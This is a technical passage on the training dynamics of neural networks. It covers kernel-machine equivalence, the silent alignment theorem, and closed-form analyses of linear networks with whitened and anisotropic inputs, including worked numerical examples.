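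Domingos also gives a version in which every coefficient is −1. It moves the loss derivative of example i inside the integral, making it part of the kernel. The coefficients are then constant, but the kernel is no longer symmetric, because its value for a pair of inputs depends on which one supplies the loss derivative. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for a closely related kernel in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They require a kernel to be symmetric and positive semidefinite (its matrix on any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues), and a kernel machine to have coefficients and a constant term that do not depend on x. By these definitions, a network trained for N steps is generally a sum of N kernel machines, each with its own kernel and coefficients.

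The sum reduces to a single kernel machine when the loss derivatives stay constant during training. Bell and colleagues obtain this for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the loss equal to minus the log-probability of the correct class, by treating the log-probabilities as the network's outputs. The derivative for the correct class is then always −1, whereas with the probability p as the output it would be −1/p, which changes as the network learns. They also set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, so that the untrained output is the same for all inputs. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, their kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs when they divided each training step into 200 parts, but not when they left the steps undivided.

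*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a kernel that compares the loss gradients of two labelled examples and accumulates the result over training. The kernel is symmetric and the kernel machine's coefficients are all −1/P, but the machine gives the loss on a labelled example rather than the network's output. With cross-entropy, this loss is minus a log-probability, so for small training steps the result agrees with that of Bell and colleagues. With squared error, it is the loss on a query whose label is already known.

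Both constructions meet the strict definition, but their kernels depend on the weights throughout training, and neither is the initial or final tangent kernel. Constant coefficients alone are a weak requirement. For any function g, the kernel g(x) g(x′) is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and it reproduces g from a single training example x_1 with coefficient 1/g(x_1), as long as g(x_1) is not zero. Calling a network a kernel machine is therefore informative only if something other than the learned function determines the kernel. The final tangent kernel meets this condition because one can compute it from the parameter gradients at the end of training and then test its predictions on new inputs.

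### Growth in scale changes only the clock

Suppose the kernel keeps its shape and changes only in size, so that K(x, x′, t) = g(t) K_∞(x, x′) for a positive function g. Define a new time h(t) = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds. Dividing the two equations of motion by dh/dt = g(t) removes g:

de/dh = −K_∞ e and df(x)/dh = k_∞(x) e.

These are the equations for a constant kernel, so the network passes through the same sequence of functions as it would with K_∞ held fixed, only faster or slower. If K_∞ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, then when 1% of the initial error remains along the first eigenvector, 32% remains along the second, whatever g is. Stopping the network early gives the same function as stopping the constant-kernel model at the corresponding value of h.

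Two conditions apply. The total h must be infinite, or the network never finishes fitting the training data. With g(t) = exp(−t), the total is 1, and 37% of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 remains. The kernel between training inputs and a new input, k_t(x), must also change only in scale. This is not guaranteed when the kernel matrix on the training set changes only in scale, because k_t(x) could still change direction.

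If the kernel only grows in scale, the trained network is still the final-kernel predictor. By the formula for the departure, the same holds for any other change in the kernel that leaves the regression weights r_t(x) unchanged.

### The silent alignment theorem

Atanasov and colleagues combine these observations in a theorem about a kernel with two phases:

K(x, x′, t) = ε K̃(x, x′, t) for t ≤ τ,

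K(x, x′, t) = g(t) K_∞(x, x′) for t > τ.

In the first phase the kernel has a small size ε, and K̃, which is of order 1, may change shape in any way. In the second phase only the scale changes, and g is continuous and tends to 1. Assume also that K_∞ is invertible on the training set. The theorem is that

f(x) = f_0(x) + k_∞(x) K_∞⁻¹ (y − f_0) + O(ετ).

The proof has five steps.

1. The errors never grow. The squared length |e_t|² changes at the rate −2 e_tᵀ K_t e_t, which is never positive, because K_t is a matrix of inner products of gradients. Hence |e_t| ≤ |e_0|.

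2. The errors hardly shrink before τ. Let m be the largest eigenvalue that K̃ reaches on the training set. The errors change at a rate of at most εm|e_0|, so |e_τ − e_0| ≤ ετm|e_0|.

3. The prediction on x hardly moves before τ either. Let m_x be the greatest length of the row of values K̃(x, x_i, t). The same reasoning gives |f_τ(x) − f_0(x)| ≤ ετm_x|e_0|.

4. After τ the kernel changes only in scale. The clock h, restarted from zero at τ, runs to infinity, and

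 f(x) = f_τ(x) + k_∞(x) ∫ exp(−hK_∞) dh e_τ = f_τ(x) + k_∞(x) K_∞⁻¹ e_τ.

5. Replacing f_τ(x) by f_0(x) and e_τ by e_0 = y − f_0 gives the final-kernel predictor. By steps 2 and 3, the replacement costs at most

 ετ|e_0| (m_x + m|k_∞(x) K_∞⁻¹|).

The theorem as printed has y where the proof gives y − f_0. The two are nearly equal when the untrained outputs f_0 are small. For the first phase, the proof doesn't use the exponential of the accumulated kernel, so the early kernels don't have to commute.

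The constant omitted by the order symbol includes |k_∞(x) K_∞⁻¹|, the length of the row of final regression weights. This length can be large if the final kernel matrix is nearly singular, and a small ετ then gives a weaker guarantee.

For a network with L layers of weights of size σ, the initial kernel has size ε ~ σ^(2L−2). The gradient for one layer is proportional to the product of the other L − 1 layers, so weights of size σ need a time of about σ/σ^(L−1) = σ^(2−L) to change direction, for a target of size 1. The product is

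ετ ~ σ^(2L−2) σ^(2−L) = σ^L,

the same order as the untrained output f_0. With σ = 0.1, this comes to:

| Layers L | Kernel size ε | Alignment time τ | ετ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.0001 |

These figures hold only if the kernel finishes aligning before its size changes by an order of magnitude. In two-layer networks, smaller initial weights delay the drop in loss without changing the alignment time, so the two phases separate. In deeper linear networks, Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the loss halves at a time of about Lσ^(2−L)/(L−2), which is 30 for three layers and σ = 0.1. Smaller initial weights lengthen this time and the alignment time by the same factor, so which happens first depends on constant factors. Alignment came first in their simulations of three-layer linear networks.

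Atanasov and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear homogeneous networks using the lazy criterion R. When the initial weights are small, R is of order σ^(−L), so the gradients change much faster than the loss in relative terms. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient, because the gradients could keep changing direction after the loss starts to fall.

The theorem leaves open which networks satisfy its assumptions. Whitened inputs help satisfy them. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) proved in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* that, in two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs and small starting weights, the learned directions align while the loss is still at its initial value. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) show in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* that with strongly anisotropic inputs, the weights turn again while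 the loss is falling. Weight decay can also produce a final-kernel predictor, regardless of when the kernel settled. Lauditi and colleagues note that there is no complete theory of when networks match their final kernels.

### A two-stage example

The theorem bounds the departure from the final-kernel predictor. For a kernel that switches once, one can calculate it exactly. Let the kernel be K_1 until time t_1 and K_2 afterwards, and let the untrained output be zero. At the switch the errors are exp(−K_1t_1) y, and the network has fitted the rest of the targets with K_1. The second kernel fits what remains:

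f(x) = k_1(x) K_1⁻¹ (I − exp(−K_1t_1)) y + k_2(x) K_2⁻¹ exp(−K_1t_1) y.

Subtracting the final-kernel predictor k_2(x) K_2⁻¹ y leaves

(k_1(x) K_1⁻¹ − k_2(x) K_2⁻¹) (I − exp(−K_1t_1)) y.

The departure is the difference between the two sets of regression weights, applied to the part of the targets that the network fitted before the switch.

The earlier example used a linear kernel xᵀMx′ with one training input (1, 1) and target 1. If M switches from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 6 and 3, the kernels before and after the switch predict 0.5 and 0.667 for the input (1, 0).

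| Error removed before the switch | Loss removed before the switch | Prediction for (1, 0) | Departure from the final-kernel predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.665 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.650 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.517 | 0.150 |

If the early kernel has the same shape but a size of 0.0001, and the switch comes at time 10, the network removes only 0.2% of the error before the switch, and the departure is about 0.0003.

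With more training examples, the network can fit them at different speeds, so the kernel may stop changing before the network fits some examples but after it fits others. Let the training inputs be (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with target 1, and let the new input be (2, 0, 1, 0). Let M be the identity until t_1 = 0.2, and afterwards have diagonal entries 3, 1, 3 and 1. The initial kernel gives both training examples a weight of 0.5 and predicts 1. The final kernel gives both a weight of 0.75 and predicts 1.5.

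The early kernel matrix is diagonal, with entries 8 and 2. At the switch, the network still has 20% of its error on the first example and 67% on the second. The trained network weights the first example by 0.55 and the second by 0.67, and predicts 1.22. Each snapshot of the kernel weights the two examples equally, and neither gives this prediction. For a single snapshot to give it, the kernel would have to settle before the network fits the faster example, whose direction has four times the variance of the other.

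Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment of this kind on real networks in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). They trained ResNet20, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (passes through the training data), then froze the tangent kernel and continued with linearized training. Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than using the initial kernel. Freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs gave essentially the same error as full training for 200 epochs.

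The experiment shows that the kernel acquires most of its useful shape early, but it does not establish that these networks end as final-kernel predictors. The linearized model keeps everything the network learned before the freeze, which corresponds to the K_1 term in the two-stage formula. Fort and colleagues also compared error rates instead of individual predictions, and stopped the linearized training when test error was lowest. After the first few epochs, the kernel kept changing slowly and steadily, including in a run with a constant learning rate.

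## Whitened inputs in linear networks

A two-layer linear network with small starting weights and whitened inputs is the simplest network that satisfies the assumptions of the silent alignment theorem. Atanasov and colleagues derived closed-form solutions for both phases of its training, in which the kernel first changes direction and then grows in scale. Much of the derivation carries over to deeper networks and networks with several outputs, but the two phases are less clearly separated there.

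Take the network f(x) = aᵀWx with N hidden units and the target y = sβ·x, where β is a unit vector and s > 0. If there are fewer examples than features, β is the direction of the part of the target that lies in the span of the training inputs. The entries of a start as random numbers with variance σ²/N, and those of W with variance σ²/D. At the start |a|² is therefore about σ², and |Wv|² is about σ²N/D for any unit vector v. With the loss averaged over examples and the inputs scaled so that Σ is the identity on their span, gradient flow gives

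da/dt = W(sβ − Wᵀa), dW/dt = a(sβ − Wᵀa)ᵀ.

The vector Wᵀa holds the D coefficients of the function that the network currently computes, so the bracket is the error in those coefficients.

### The alignment phase

At the start Wᵀa is of order σ², and the bracket is almost exactly sβ. Write w = Wβ for the response of the hidden units to a unit input along β. The equations become

da/dt = s w, dw/dt = s a.

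The sum a + w grows as e^(st) and the difference a − w decays as e^(−st), so the two vectors become equal. For a unit vector v perpendicular to β, Wv stays at its initial value because sβ·v = 0.

The kernel is xᵀMx′ with M = WᵀW + |a|² I. Two numbers describe its growth. One is q = ½βᵀMβ = ½(|a|² + |w|²), half the size of M along β. The other is r = a·w, the learned coefficient along β, which has to reach s. They obey

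dq/dt = 2s r, dr/dt = 2s q.

When D is large, r starts near zero (its standard deviation is σ²/√D), and the solution is

q = q0 cosh(2st), r = q0 sinh(2st), with q0 = ½σ²(1 + N/D).

Both functions approach ½q0 e^(2st). Along β, M has size |a|² + |w|² = 2q. Along a perpendicular direction v it has size |a|² + |Wv|², which is q plus a remainder of order σ². Hence

M ≈ q0 cosh(2st) (I + ββᵀ) + terms left over from the initial weights.

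The learned part grows by a factor of e² in every interval of length 1/s. The time it takes to dominate does not depend on σ, the size of the starting weights, because the early equations are linear in the weights and σ multiplies everything equally.

The initial weights also tilt the top eigenvector of M away from β. When N = D, the angle between them is about 1/√cosh(2st) once it is small, or 11 degrees at t = 2/s and 1.5 degrees at t = 4/s. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the linearized solution holds to order σ² for times well below ln(s/σ²)/(4s). This range includes the alignment time 1/s only if σ² is much smaller than s.

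### The balance law and the fitting phase

As the output grows, the term Wᵀa in the bracket is no longer negligible. A conservation law then restricts the weights. With g for the bracket, the four terms in the derivative of aaᵀ − WWᵀ are

W g aᵀ + a gᵀWᵀ − a gᵀWᵀ − W g aᵀ = 0.

The N × N matrix aaᵀ − WWᵀ therefore keeps its initial value, which is of order σ². For a single hidden unit, this means that δ = a² − |w|² is constant, a fact that Kunin and colleagues use.

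By the time |a|² is much larger than σ², WWᵀ must nearly equal aaᵀ. W then has one large singular value, equal to |a|, and the rest are of order σ. The alignment phase has already fixed the input direction of the large one, so W = aβᵀ up to corrections of order σ. Substituting this, with u = |a|, turns the bracket into (s − u²)β. Both layers now grow without turning, and

K(x, x′) = u² xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x′, d(u²)/dt = 2u²(s − u²).

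The scale u² follows a sigmoid from its small initial value to s. This step requires whitened inputs, because a general covariance would put Σ in front of the bracket and the driving vector would no longer be parallel to β.

The law keeps the layers balanced only if they start balanced. *From Lazy to Rich* shows that as the imbalance between the layers grows, in either direction, the learning curves change from sigmoidal to exponential, like those of a shallow network.

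Before the kernel analysis, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the sigmoidal learning curve for whitened inputs in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They initialized each layer along the singular directions of the task. These directions stay fixed during training, so there is no alignment phase and only the network's strength along each direction changes. A direction with singular value s takes time proportional to 1/s to learn, up to a logarithmic factor.

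Saxe and colleagues also trained networks from small random weights, on 32 orthogonal input patterns with 1,000 outputs each, and found that the learning curves stayed close to the exact solution. The curves agree because small random weights reach the aligned arrangement within a few multiples of 1/s, well before the sigmoid starts to rise.

### Worked numbers

Joining the two phases gives formulas for the whole of training, accurate up to corrections of order σ²:

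q(t) = 2s cosh(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + 2s/q0),

r(t) = 2s sinh(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + 2s/q0).

At early times the denominator is close to 2s/q0 and the formulas reduce to those of the alignment phase. At late times both tend to s. For small q0, the output reaches half its target at

t = ln(2s/q0)/(2s).

The table uses s = 1 and N = D, so q0 = σ². The output is r(t) as a fraction of the target. The kernel ratio is the size of M, with the initial weights included, along β divided by its average size in the other directions. This ratio is 1 for an isotropic kernel and 2 for I + ββᵀ.

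| Time | Output, σ = 10⁻⁴ | Kernel ratio, σ = 10⁻⁴ | Output, σ = 0.5 | Kernel ratio, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4·10⁻⁸ | 1.58 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 3·10⁻⁷ | 1.93 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.5·10⁻⁵ | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 9.56 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

With σ = 10⁻⁴, by t = 2 the learned part of the kernel has grown to 27 times its initial size, while the output is still about 3·10⁻⁷ of its target. The kernel then keeps its shape for the more than seven units of time the network takes to fit half the target.

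With σ = 0.5, the output reaches half its target near t = 1, when the kernel has made little more than half of its total change, so the phases are no longer separate. The linearized solution is valid only at times well below 0.35, which is already shorter than the alignment time. The neglected corrections are of order σ² = 0.25, so the values in this half of the table are only rough.

In their main text, Atanasov and colleagues estimate that fitting starts at ln(s/σ²)/s, which is 18.4 for σ = 10⁻⁴. This is about twice the time given by their closed formula, because the estimate uses e^(st) where the sigmoid contains e^(2st). Correcting the estimate halves the fitting time, but the argument for separate phases still holds. In their simulations, the formulas for q and r closely matched networks with 25 inputs and 10 hidden units trained on synthetic data, and networks with 784 inputs and 100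 hidden units trained on whitened images of two handwritten digits.

### Every aligned kernel gives the same function

In a whitened linear network, kernel regression with the final kernel gives the learned function sβ·x, but this is less informative than it looks because the plain linear kernel gives the same function. For the kernel xᵀ(I + Aββᵀ)x′ with any A ≥ 0, let X be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, kernel regression produces the only coefficient vector of the form (I + Aββᵀ)Xα that fits the training data. The vector sβ fits the data, and it has this form because (I + Aββᵀ)⁻¹β = β/(1 + A) and β lies in the span of the inputs. Kernel regression therefore gives sβ·x for every value of A, including A = 0, which is the plain linear kernel.

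Atanasov and colleagues point out that kernel regression with the kernel from any point on the aligned trajectory would give the network's final function. When the hidden layer is much wider than the input, the initial kernel is nearly isotropic and also gives this function. Experiments on linear networks can therefore confirm that the two phases occur, but showing from predictions that the network's function comes from its final kernel rather than its initial one requires a nonlinear network.

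The turn of the kernel does change how easily the network learns another task. Suppose a new target also points along β, and the network trains on a single new input. The input has squared length 100, of which 1 lies along β. Kernel regression then recovers a fraction (1 + A)/(100 + A) of the target, which is 1% for A = 0 and 9% for A = 9. Atanasov and colleagues calculated the expected error for any new target and any number of random examples. The error is lowest when the new target is strongly correlated with β. When the two coincide, stretching the kernel further along β reduces the error.

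### The kernel of a deeper linear network

A linear network with L weight layers computes f(x) = w_Lᵀ W_(L−1) ⋯ W_1 x. Gradient flow conserves the difference W_ℓ W_ℓᵀ − W_(ℓ+1)ᵀ W_(ℓ+1) between each pair of neighbouring layers, for any loss that depends on the weights only through the outputs. With small starting weights these differences are of order σ². The last layer is a single vector, so once the weights have grown, the layer before it must be nearly rank one, and so must every earlier layer in turn. All layers share one singular value u:

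w_L = u r_L, W_ℓ = u r_(ℓ+1) r_ℓᵀ,

where the r_ℓ are unit vectors and r_1 is the input direction to which the network responds.

The kernel is a sum over layers. The gradient with respect to W_ℓ is the product of a backward vector, which collects the layers after ℓ, and the activations that enter layer ℓ. Its contribution to the kernel is the squared length of the backward vector, u^(2(L−ℓ)), times the inner product of the activations on the two inputs. For ℓ = 1 the activations are the inputs themselves, and the contribution is u^(2L−2) x·x′. For each of the other L − 1 layers, the activations are u^(ℓ−1)(r_1·x) r_ℓ, and the contribution is u^(2L−2)(r_1·x)(r_1·x′). Adding them gives

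K(x, x′) = u^(2L−2) xᵀ[I + (L − 1) r_1r_1ᵀ]x′.

At the end of training r_1 = β and u^L = s, so the final kernel is

K(x, x′) = s^(2−2/L) xᵀ[I + (L − 1)ββᵀ]x′.

The main text of Atanasov and colleagues has the same formula for the kernel during training. In one place, their appendix attaches the factor L − 1 to I instead, and it gives the final prefactor as s^(2L−2). For L = 2, the formula gives a final prefactor of s, which matches the sigmoid solution, while the appendix's expression gives s². For L = 3 and s = 8, each layer ends at u = 2, so the prefactor is 2⁴ = 16, while s^(2L−2) is 4,096.

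The final kernel is L times as large along β as in perpendicular directions. With n = min(P, D) independent whitened directions, its kernel-target alignment on the training set is L/√(L² + n − 1). For n = 30 this is 0.18 for an isotropic kernel, 0.35 for two layers and 0.88 for ten. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* also predicts that alignment grows with depth. A perfectly aligned kernel can still have a low score when n is large. With n = 1,000, a perfectly aligned two-layer kernel scores only 0.06, compared with 0.03 for an isotropic kernel.

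### Time scales by depth

With aligned layers, du/dt = u^(L−1)(s − u^L). The output coefficient c = u^L then obeys

dc/dt = L c^(2−2/L)(s − c),

which is the equation of Saxe and colleagues for deep networks. For L > 2 and a small start at u = σ, the output stays small until a time of about σ^(2−L)/((L − 2)s) and then rises abruptly. Atanasov and colleagues leave the factor L out of the equation for c, and their estimate of the fitting time is L times longer. For three layers, σ = 0.1 and s = 1, the corrected estimate is 10 instead of 30.

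Integrating the equation for u from an aligned start with s = 1 gives these times to half the target output:

| Weight layers L | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |

The growth with depth occurs because every layer starts at the same size σ, so the starting output σ^L shrinks with depth. Saxe and colleagues instead fixed the starting output strength at 0.001 and tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. On handwritten digits, the number of training steps their linear networks needed levelled off as depth increased to about 100 layers.

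The alignment time also scales as σ^(2−L), because σ disappears from the early equations when weights are measured in units of σ and time in units of σ^(2−L). For three or more layers, reducing σ therefore does not increase the ratio of the two times.

Atanasov and colleagues simulated three-layer networks with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units. At every σ they tried, the first layer aligned halfway with β before the loss had halved.

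Part of the reason is how far the weights have to grow. For the output to reach a fraction φ of its target, u has to reach (φs)^(1/L), while the first-layer weights in the other directions stay at about σ. The leftover part of W_1ᵀW_1 is then about σ²/(φs)^(2/L) times the learned part. For three layers, s = 1 and an output at 1% of its target, this ratio is 0.22 for σ = 0.1 and 0.002 for σ = 0.01. A smaller σ therefore gives a cleaner kernel when the loss begins to fall, although it does not lengthen the wait relative to the alignment time.

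*Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for homogeneous networks of degree L > 2 whose gradients vary smoothly enough. This includes deep linear networks but excludes deep ReLU networks. For any chosen accuracy and a sufficiently small initialization scale σ, the weight vector has either nearly settled on a direction or shrunk to a much smaller size by a time of order σ^(2−L), when the weights are still at most of order σ. The outcome depends on the random starting direction.

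The limiting direction is a stationary point of the correlation ∑_i y_i f(x_i) over weight vectors of length 1. In a deep linear network with whitened inputs, the layers are aligned at any such point with positive correlation. This is because each layer is proportional to its own gradient at a stationary point. The gradient for the first layer is some vector times βᵀ, so W_1 responds only to the input's component along β, and the same reasoning then applies to each later layer in turn. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) extends the argument past the early phase, showing that a network with small enough initial weights leaves the neighbourhood of zero along the same path as one that starts exactly in a stationary direction.

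These theorems hold for sufficiently small σ but do not give a useful estimate of how small it must be, so the order of alignment and growth in an actual network has to be determined empirically. Martin and colleagues still list a rigorous account of this order in deeper networks as an open problem.

### Several outputs

A network with C outputs learns a matrix of targets, whose singular value decomposition is ∑_α s_α z_α v_αᵀ. Mode α links the input direction v_α to the output direction z_α with strength s_α. In a two-layer network, mode α aligns on a time scale 1/s_α and reaches half its strength at about ln(2s_α/σ²)/(2s_α), if N = D and each mode starts like the single output. The kernel can settle before any fitting begins only if the slowest alignment precedes the fastest fitting:

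1/s_min ≪ ln(2s_max/σ²)/(2s_max).

Atanasov and colleagues give this condition without the factors of 2. For σ = 10⁻⁴ and s_max = 1, the right side is 9.6. A weakest mode of strength 0.5 aligns in a time of about 2 and meets the condition, but one of strength 0.05 takes about 20 and does not. The right side grows only logarithmically as σ shrinks, so a hundredfold range of strengths would require σ below about 10⁻⁴³.

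Martin and colleagues found that the gaps between strengths also matter. In the limit of small starting weights, the squared error in the k strongest input directions decays at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t), so a network needs a long time to separate two modes of similar strength. If the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, the strengths can fill a continuous range without gaps, and the bound they prove for this case falls only as 1/t.

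Even after alignment is complete, the kernel may not grow only in scale. Suppose two modes of strengths 1 and 0.5 start at the same size with σ = 10⁻⁴. The network reaches half the strength of the first mode at t = 9.6 and half the strength of the second at t = 18.4. At t = 13 the first mode contributes over 400 times as much to the kernel as the second, but by the end of training it contributes only twice as much. The kernel's shape therefore changes after a large part of the loss has gone, even though its directions stay fixed. This does not affect the final function of a whitened linear network, because each of these kernels again gives the same predictor.

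In a classification task, the strengths are nearly equal when the classes are similar in size. This is because the strengths are proportional to the square roots of the class sizes, provided that the whitened training inputs are linearly independent and each target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on whitened handwritten digits from all ten classes. The loss and alignment curves for two-layer networks looked much like those for a single output.

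In the same experiments, with σ^L = 10⁻⁴ at every depth, deeper networks learned the modes far apart in time, and alignment no longer clearly preceded the fall in the loss. For two modes of strengths 1 and 0.9, a two-layer network learns them at times 4.9 and 5.4, a three-layer network at about 21.5 and 23.9, and a four-layer network at about 50 and 56. Once a mode starts to rise, it finishes within a time of order 1/s_α at any depth, so as the gap between modes grows, the single drop in the loss breaks up into steps.

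The condition for silent alignment also no longer depends on σ when L > 2. The slowest alignment takes a time of order σ^(2−L)/s_min, and the fastest fitting takes about σ^(2−L)/((L − 2)s_max). The ratio of alignment time to fitting time is therefore of order (L − 2)s_max/s_min. Smaller starting weights cannot reduce this ratio, and greater depth or a wider range of strengths increases it, so that alignment is slower relative to fitting.

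## Anisotropic inputs in linear networks

When the inputs are whitened, the first layer of a linear network turns towards the target direction β while the loss is still flat, and keeps that direction for the rest of training. With most other covariances, it turns towards Σβ, the correlation between inputs and targets, before the loss falls, and then towards β while the loss is falling. The second turn violates the assumptions of the silent alignment theorem, but in a linear network it doesn't change the learned function.

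### The turn towards Σβ

Take the two-layer network f(x) = aᵀWx with small random starting weights and the target y = sβ·x. With a general covariance, gradient flow gives

da/dt = WΣ(sβ − Wᵀa), dW/dt = a(sβ − Wᵀa)ᵀΣ.

The only difference from the whitened case is the factor Σ. While the output is negligible, the vector that drives both layers is sΣβ. Write c = |Σβ| for its length (without s), v = Σβ/c for its direction, and w = Wv for the response of the hidden units to a unit input along v. Then

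da/dt = sc w, dw/dt = sc a.

These are the early equations for whitened inputs, with v in place of β and sc in place of s. As before, a and w become equal, W approaches avᵀ, and the learned part of the kernel is

K(x, x′) ≈ |a|² xᵀ(I + vvᵀ)x′.

This takes a time of about 1/(sc), whatever the size of the starting weights.

In their appendix, Atanasov and colleagues print ΣββᵀΣ/√(βᵀΣ²β) where this formula has vvᵀ. The square root equals c, but the denominator should be c² because v is the unit vector Σβ/c. Their solution for the early growth of the weights confirms this, since it gives |WΣβ|² = c²|a|², as does W = avᵀ. The printed coefficient makes the kernel's extra strength along v too large by a factor of c. For inputs with unit variance in every direction, c = 1 and the two expressions agree.

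The vector v weights each principal component of β by the variance of the inputs along it, so it points more towards the directions in which the inputs vary most. The cosine of its angle with β is βᵀΣβ/|Σβ|. If β has equal squared components along all D principal directions, the cosine is the square root of the effective dimension divided by D. For the power law that Paquette and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, extended over all 3,072 directions, the effective dimension is about 10 and the angle is about 87°. For such a target, the first layer would start training by turning towards a direction almost perpendicular to its final one.

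### Why the turn towards β cannot be silent

After the early phase, a single unit vector r gives the input direction to which the first layer responds, and a single number u gives the size of both layers. The network's coefficients are Wᵀa = u²r. Substituting this form into the gradient flow equations gives

dr/dt = (I − rrᵀ) Σ(sβ − u²r), du/dt = u rᵀΣ(sβ − u²r).

The matrix I − rrᵀ removes the component along r, so r keeps its length of 1. If u² is much smaller than s, the direction r = v is a resting point, because Σβ is parallel to v. At larger u², putting r = v into the first equation leaves

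dr/dt = −u²(I − vvᵀ)Σv.

The first layer turns away from v at a speed proportional to u², which is also the size of the network's output. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before the output grows, but the first layer does not begin to turn until the output has grown, so no choice of σ can complete the turn before then. For a deeper network, Atanasov and colleagues derive an equation for the first layer that gives the same result, with u^L in place of u² and an extra factor u^(L−2) that speeds up or slows down the whole motion.

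Training ends when u²r = sβ, so r = β and the final kernel is s xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x′ for any covariance.

The turn is absent if Σv is parallel to v, which happens only if β is an eigenvector of Σ. Here, as for whitened inputs, β is the direction of the part of the target that lies in the span of the training inputs. Whitening makes every direction in that span an eigenvector, so it is sufficient to prevent the turn. For a single target, though, β only needs to lie along a principal direction of the inputs.

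### One enlarged input direction

Watanabe and colleagues worked out the whole of training for the simplest anisotropic covariance,

Σ = I + ρμμᵀ,

where μ is a unit vector. The inputs have variance 1 + ρ along μ and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance. The other parameter is the overlap A = μ·β between the enlarged direction and the target, and the target has size s = 1.

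Only two input directions matter. One is v, and the other is the unit vector n that is perpendicular to v and lies in the plane of v and β. The first-layer weights in all remaining directions stay at their starting size. Let w_v and w_n be the components of ur along v and n, and let |w|² = w_v² + w_n². The balance between the layers fixes |a| = |w|, which leaves two equations:

dw_v/dt = c|w| − |w|²(V_v w_v − ν w_n)

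dw_n/dt = |w|²(ν w_v − V_n w_n)

V_v and V_n are the input variances along v and n, and ν is minus the covariance between them, with the sign of n chosen so that ν is not negative. Only w_v is driven from the start, by the term c|w|. The component w_n grows only through its coupling ν to w_v.

Watanabe and colleagues proved that, in the limit of many examples, the full network follows these two equations to within a constant times σ at all times. The weights grow exponentially for a time of order ln(1/σ), which is long enough to amplify an error of size σ to size 1. To avoid this, the proof splits the weights into a part that grows (the sum of the two layers) and a part that decays (the difference), then chooses the starting point of the two-variable system so that the growing part matches exactly and the whole initial error is in the decaying part.

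**Early phase.** While w_v is small, w_n is about (ν/3c) w_v³, so the direction has moved away from v by an angle of only (ν/3c) w_v². Without w_n, the first equation becomes dw_v/dt = c w_v − V_v w_v³. Its solution is the same sigmoid as for whitened inputs. It rises after a time of about

ln(c/(V_v σ²))/(2c)

and levels off at w_v² = c/V_v, which is the best fit to the targets that uses the direction v alone.

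**Later phase.** Then w_n rises towards its final value. With q = ν/V_n, the time it needs to reach a fraction z of that value is at most

(1/V_n) [ln(1/(1 − z)) + q arctan(qz) + ½ ln(1 + q²z²)],

provided that w_v does not drop below its own final value in the meantime. The starting scale σ does not appear in this bound. The time depends mainly on V_n, the variance along the direction that the network has yet to learn.

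The coupling is ν = ρ(1 + ρ)A√(1 − A²)/c². It is zero when the inputs are isotropic (ρ = 0), when β is perpendicular to μ (A = 0), or when β is parallel to μ (A = 1). In all three cases there is no later phase, and β is an eigenvector of Σ, as the general argument requires.

### A spike of 20 and an overlap of 0.3

In their main simulation, Watanabe and colleagues set ρ = 20 and A = 0.3 and trained a network with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units on 10,000 examples, starting from σ = 10⁻⁵. The weights moved almost straight along v, turned sharply, and continued along n until they reached the target. This trajectory lay close to the solution of the two-variable system.

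The quantities in this setting follow from the squared components of β, which are 0.09 along μ and 0.91 perpendicular to it:

- βᵀΣβ = 0.91 + 0.09 · 21 = 2.8, the variance of the targets.
- c² = βᵀΣ²β = 0.91 + 0.09 · 21² = 40.6, so c = 6.37.
- The cosine of the angle between v and β is 2.8/6.37 = 0.439, and the angle is 64°. The vector v is only 9° from μ.
- V_v = 20.55, V_n = 1.45 and ν = 2.96.

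The best fit along v has coefficient c/V_v = 0.31 and removes c²/V_v = 1.98 of the variance of 2.8, or 71% of the loss.

With the learning rate at 1 and the loss defined as half the mean squared error, the early phase lasts about 1.7 units of time. The bound for the later phase implies that w_n takes at most 4.2 units to reach 95% of its final value. The two phases overlap slightly. In a numerical solution of the two equations, the kernel's favoured direction has turned by about 6° when the loss has fallen by 71%, and is halfway to β when the loss has fallen by 83%. Most of the turn therefore takes place during the last 29% of the fall in loss.

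For any covariance, the share of the loss that the best fit along v removes is

(βᵀΣ²β)² / (βᵀΣβ · βᵀΣ³β),

which is 1 only if β is an eigenvector. The table gives this share for a spike of 20 and several overlaps, with σ = 10⁻⁵ for the time of the early phase.

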